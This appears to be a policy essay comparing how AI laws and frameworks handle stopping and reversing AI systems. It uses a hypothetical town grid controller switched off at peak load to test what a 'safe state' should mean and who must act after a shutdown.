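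A 2026 California bill, SB 1011, would require utilities to have a process for qualified staff to override automated decision systems, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026). Before using a high-risk system in live operation, a utility would need a safety plan and would have to run the system in a staging mode, which could let staff practise switching it off. But the bill went to the inactive file on 28 May at Senator McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

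### Reversing what an agent did

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing AI agents in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus. Principle 8, *interruptibility*, is that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reverting the agent's effects there when necessary, "and not only halting its execution".

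This goes further than the California bill and Montana's law because it assigns responsibility for what the agent leaves behind. But it isn't law, and the responsible party may be "the deployer, the platform provider, or both". If both are responsible, each may wait for the other to act, though a contract could specify who has to reverse what.

The companion report describes ways to put the principle into practice. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework adds steps between running and stopping. It can slow the agent's use of tools, then cut the agent off from sensitive resources, and it uses a permanent kill switch only in critical cases. Google Cloud proposes grouping an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit, much like a database transaction. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, recommends human approval before irreversible actions and kill switches that run on a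 separate system the agent can't reach.

### Switching off a grid controller at peak load

Suppose an AI system balances a town's electricity grid. At 7 pm in winter, the town would draw 12 megawatts (MW) if nothing limited its demand, but its supply line can carry only 10. The AI makes up the difference by taking 1 MW from a large battery and delaying 1 MW of electric car charging. If the line carries more than 10 MW for ten minutes, protective equipment cuts off the whole town. The peak lasts until 9 pm, but the battery will run out at 8:30.

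Somebody switches the AI off at 7 pm. What happens next depends on the equipment it was controlling:

| When the AI's commands stop | Load on the line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The battery switches off and the cars start charging | 12 MW | The town loses power at 7:10 |
| The battery and chargers keep following the last command | 10 MW, then 11 MW from 8:30 | The town loses power at 8:40 unless somebody steps in |
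| A simple backup controller takes over and disconnects 1 MW of less essential users when the battery runs out | 10 MW | Some users lose power for half an hour |

The AI may have shut down perfectly in all three cases. In the second case, the grid was safe when the AI stopped but didn't stay safe long enough. Following the last command would also be a bad rule if the AI had been faulty. If it had mistakenly ordered the battery to charge at 1 MW, the load would stay at 12 MW after the stop.

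These are the main requirements of each text, assuming that it applies to this system:

| Text | Before the stop | At the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The provider makes a safe stop possible | The system halts in a safe state | No rule on how long the state must stay safe or who takes over |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer builds the off switch and describes when it would use it | The developer considers disruption to infrastructure | Nothing on restoring the service |
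| Montana's SB 212, first version | The deployer tests a fallback every year | The deployer considers disruption and returns control to people within a reasonable time | The deployer can continue operations without the AI |
| Montana's SB 212, as enacted | The deployer writes a risk policy at some point after deployment | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Singapore Consensus, Principle 8 | Developers build controls that the agent can't tamper with | People can stop the agent safely | Whoever controls the environment reverts the agent's effects when necessary |

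On the broad reading of Article 14, the immediate overload clearly fails and the backup controller probably passes. The case in which the equipment follows the last command is uncertain, because it depends on whether a state that is safe for 90 minutes counts as safe.

SB 1047 would probably not have covered this system, because a program that balances a town's grid needs far less computing than the bill's threshold. The bill could have applied if the program relied on a very large model in the developer's data centre. The developer would then have had to consider a blackout, but it might not have known that the town's battery would be empty by 8:30.

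Applying Principle 8 mechanically creates the opposite problem. At 7 pm, the battery is running and the cars are waiting because of the AI. Reversing both would put 12 MW on the line and cause the blackout. The words "when necessary" allow the operator to leave both in place until the peak has passed. Principle 8 works best when the earlier state is still good, as with a file that nobody has touched since the agent changed it. Demand on a grid keeps changing, so the operator may need a new arrangement instead of the old one.

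Montana's first version comes closest to requiring the backup controller, because it is the only text that requires the deployer to be able to continue without the AI. It doesn't define "a reasonable amount of time", but the example suggests how an engineer could work it out. People have ten minutes to take control if the battery and chargers return to their usual settings, and 100 minutes if the equipment follows the last command.

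### Whether a law should define a safe state

A general law can reasonably leave "safe state" undefined. The AI Act covers hiring software as well as power grids. For a program that ranks job applicants, a safe halt might mean that recruiters read the remaining applications themselves, while for a power grid it might mean keeping a line below 10 MW. Even for a single machine, the right state can depend on why somebody stopped it. If the law defined a safe state as having no power, that would suit a saw, but a two-legged robot would fall over. A provider who knows the system can make a better choice, and a standards body can usually correct a technical mistake more easily than a legislature can.

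But leaving "safe state" undefined also lets a provider choose the interpretation that is cheapest to meet. The provider of the grid system could say that its program always shuts down cleanly and leave the town to deal with the battery. National authorities might also interpret the term differently, and a deployer that buys the system can't tell from the term what it still has to prepare. Some narrower rules are more specific because each covers one kind of system. Vehicle rules describe the stopped condition a car should reach, machinery rules forbid letting a held load fall in a power failure, and EU trading rules require firms to be able to shut down without disorderly trading. These rules are therefore a better model for sector standards than for the AI Act itself.

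A general law could leave the state undefined but require the provider to describe the condition the system leaves behind, how long that condition remains acceptable, and who has to act before then. For the grid, the provider might specify that the battery keeps running and the cars stay off, that this is safe for 90 minutes, and that the utility's control room takes over. A buyer could then check whether the control room has enough staff, and a regulator whether 90 minutes is realistic.

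The deployer would still have to test the arrangement, and the result would depend on the timing. A test at 3 am, when the town draws only 4 MW, would pass even if the battery switched off and every car started charging. A test at the winter peak could cause a blackout if the fallback failed. It would be better to test on an evening when the town would draw 9 MW without the AI. The staff could see whether the battery kept running and the cars stayed off charge, and the line could still carry the load if the fallback failed.
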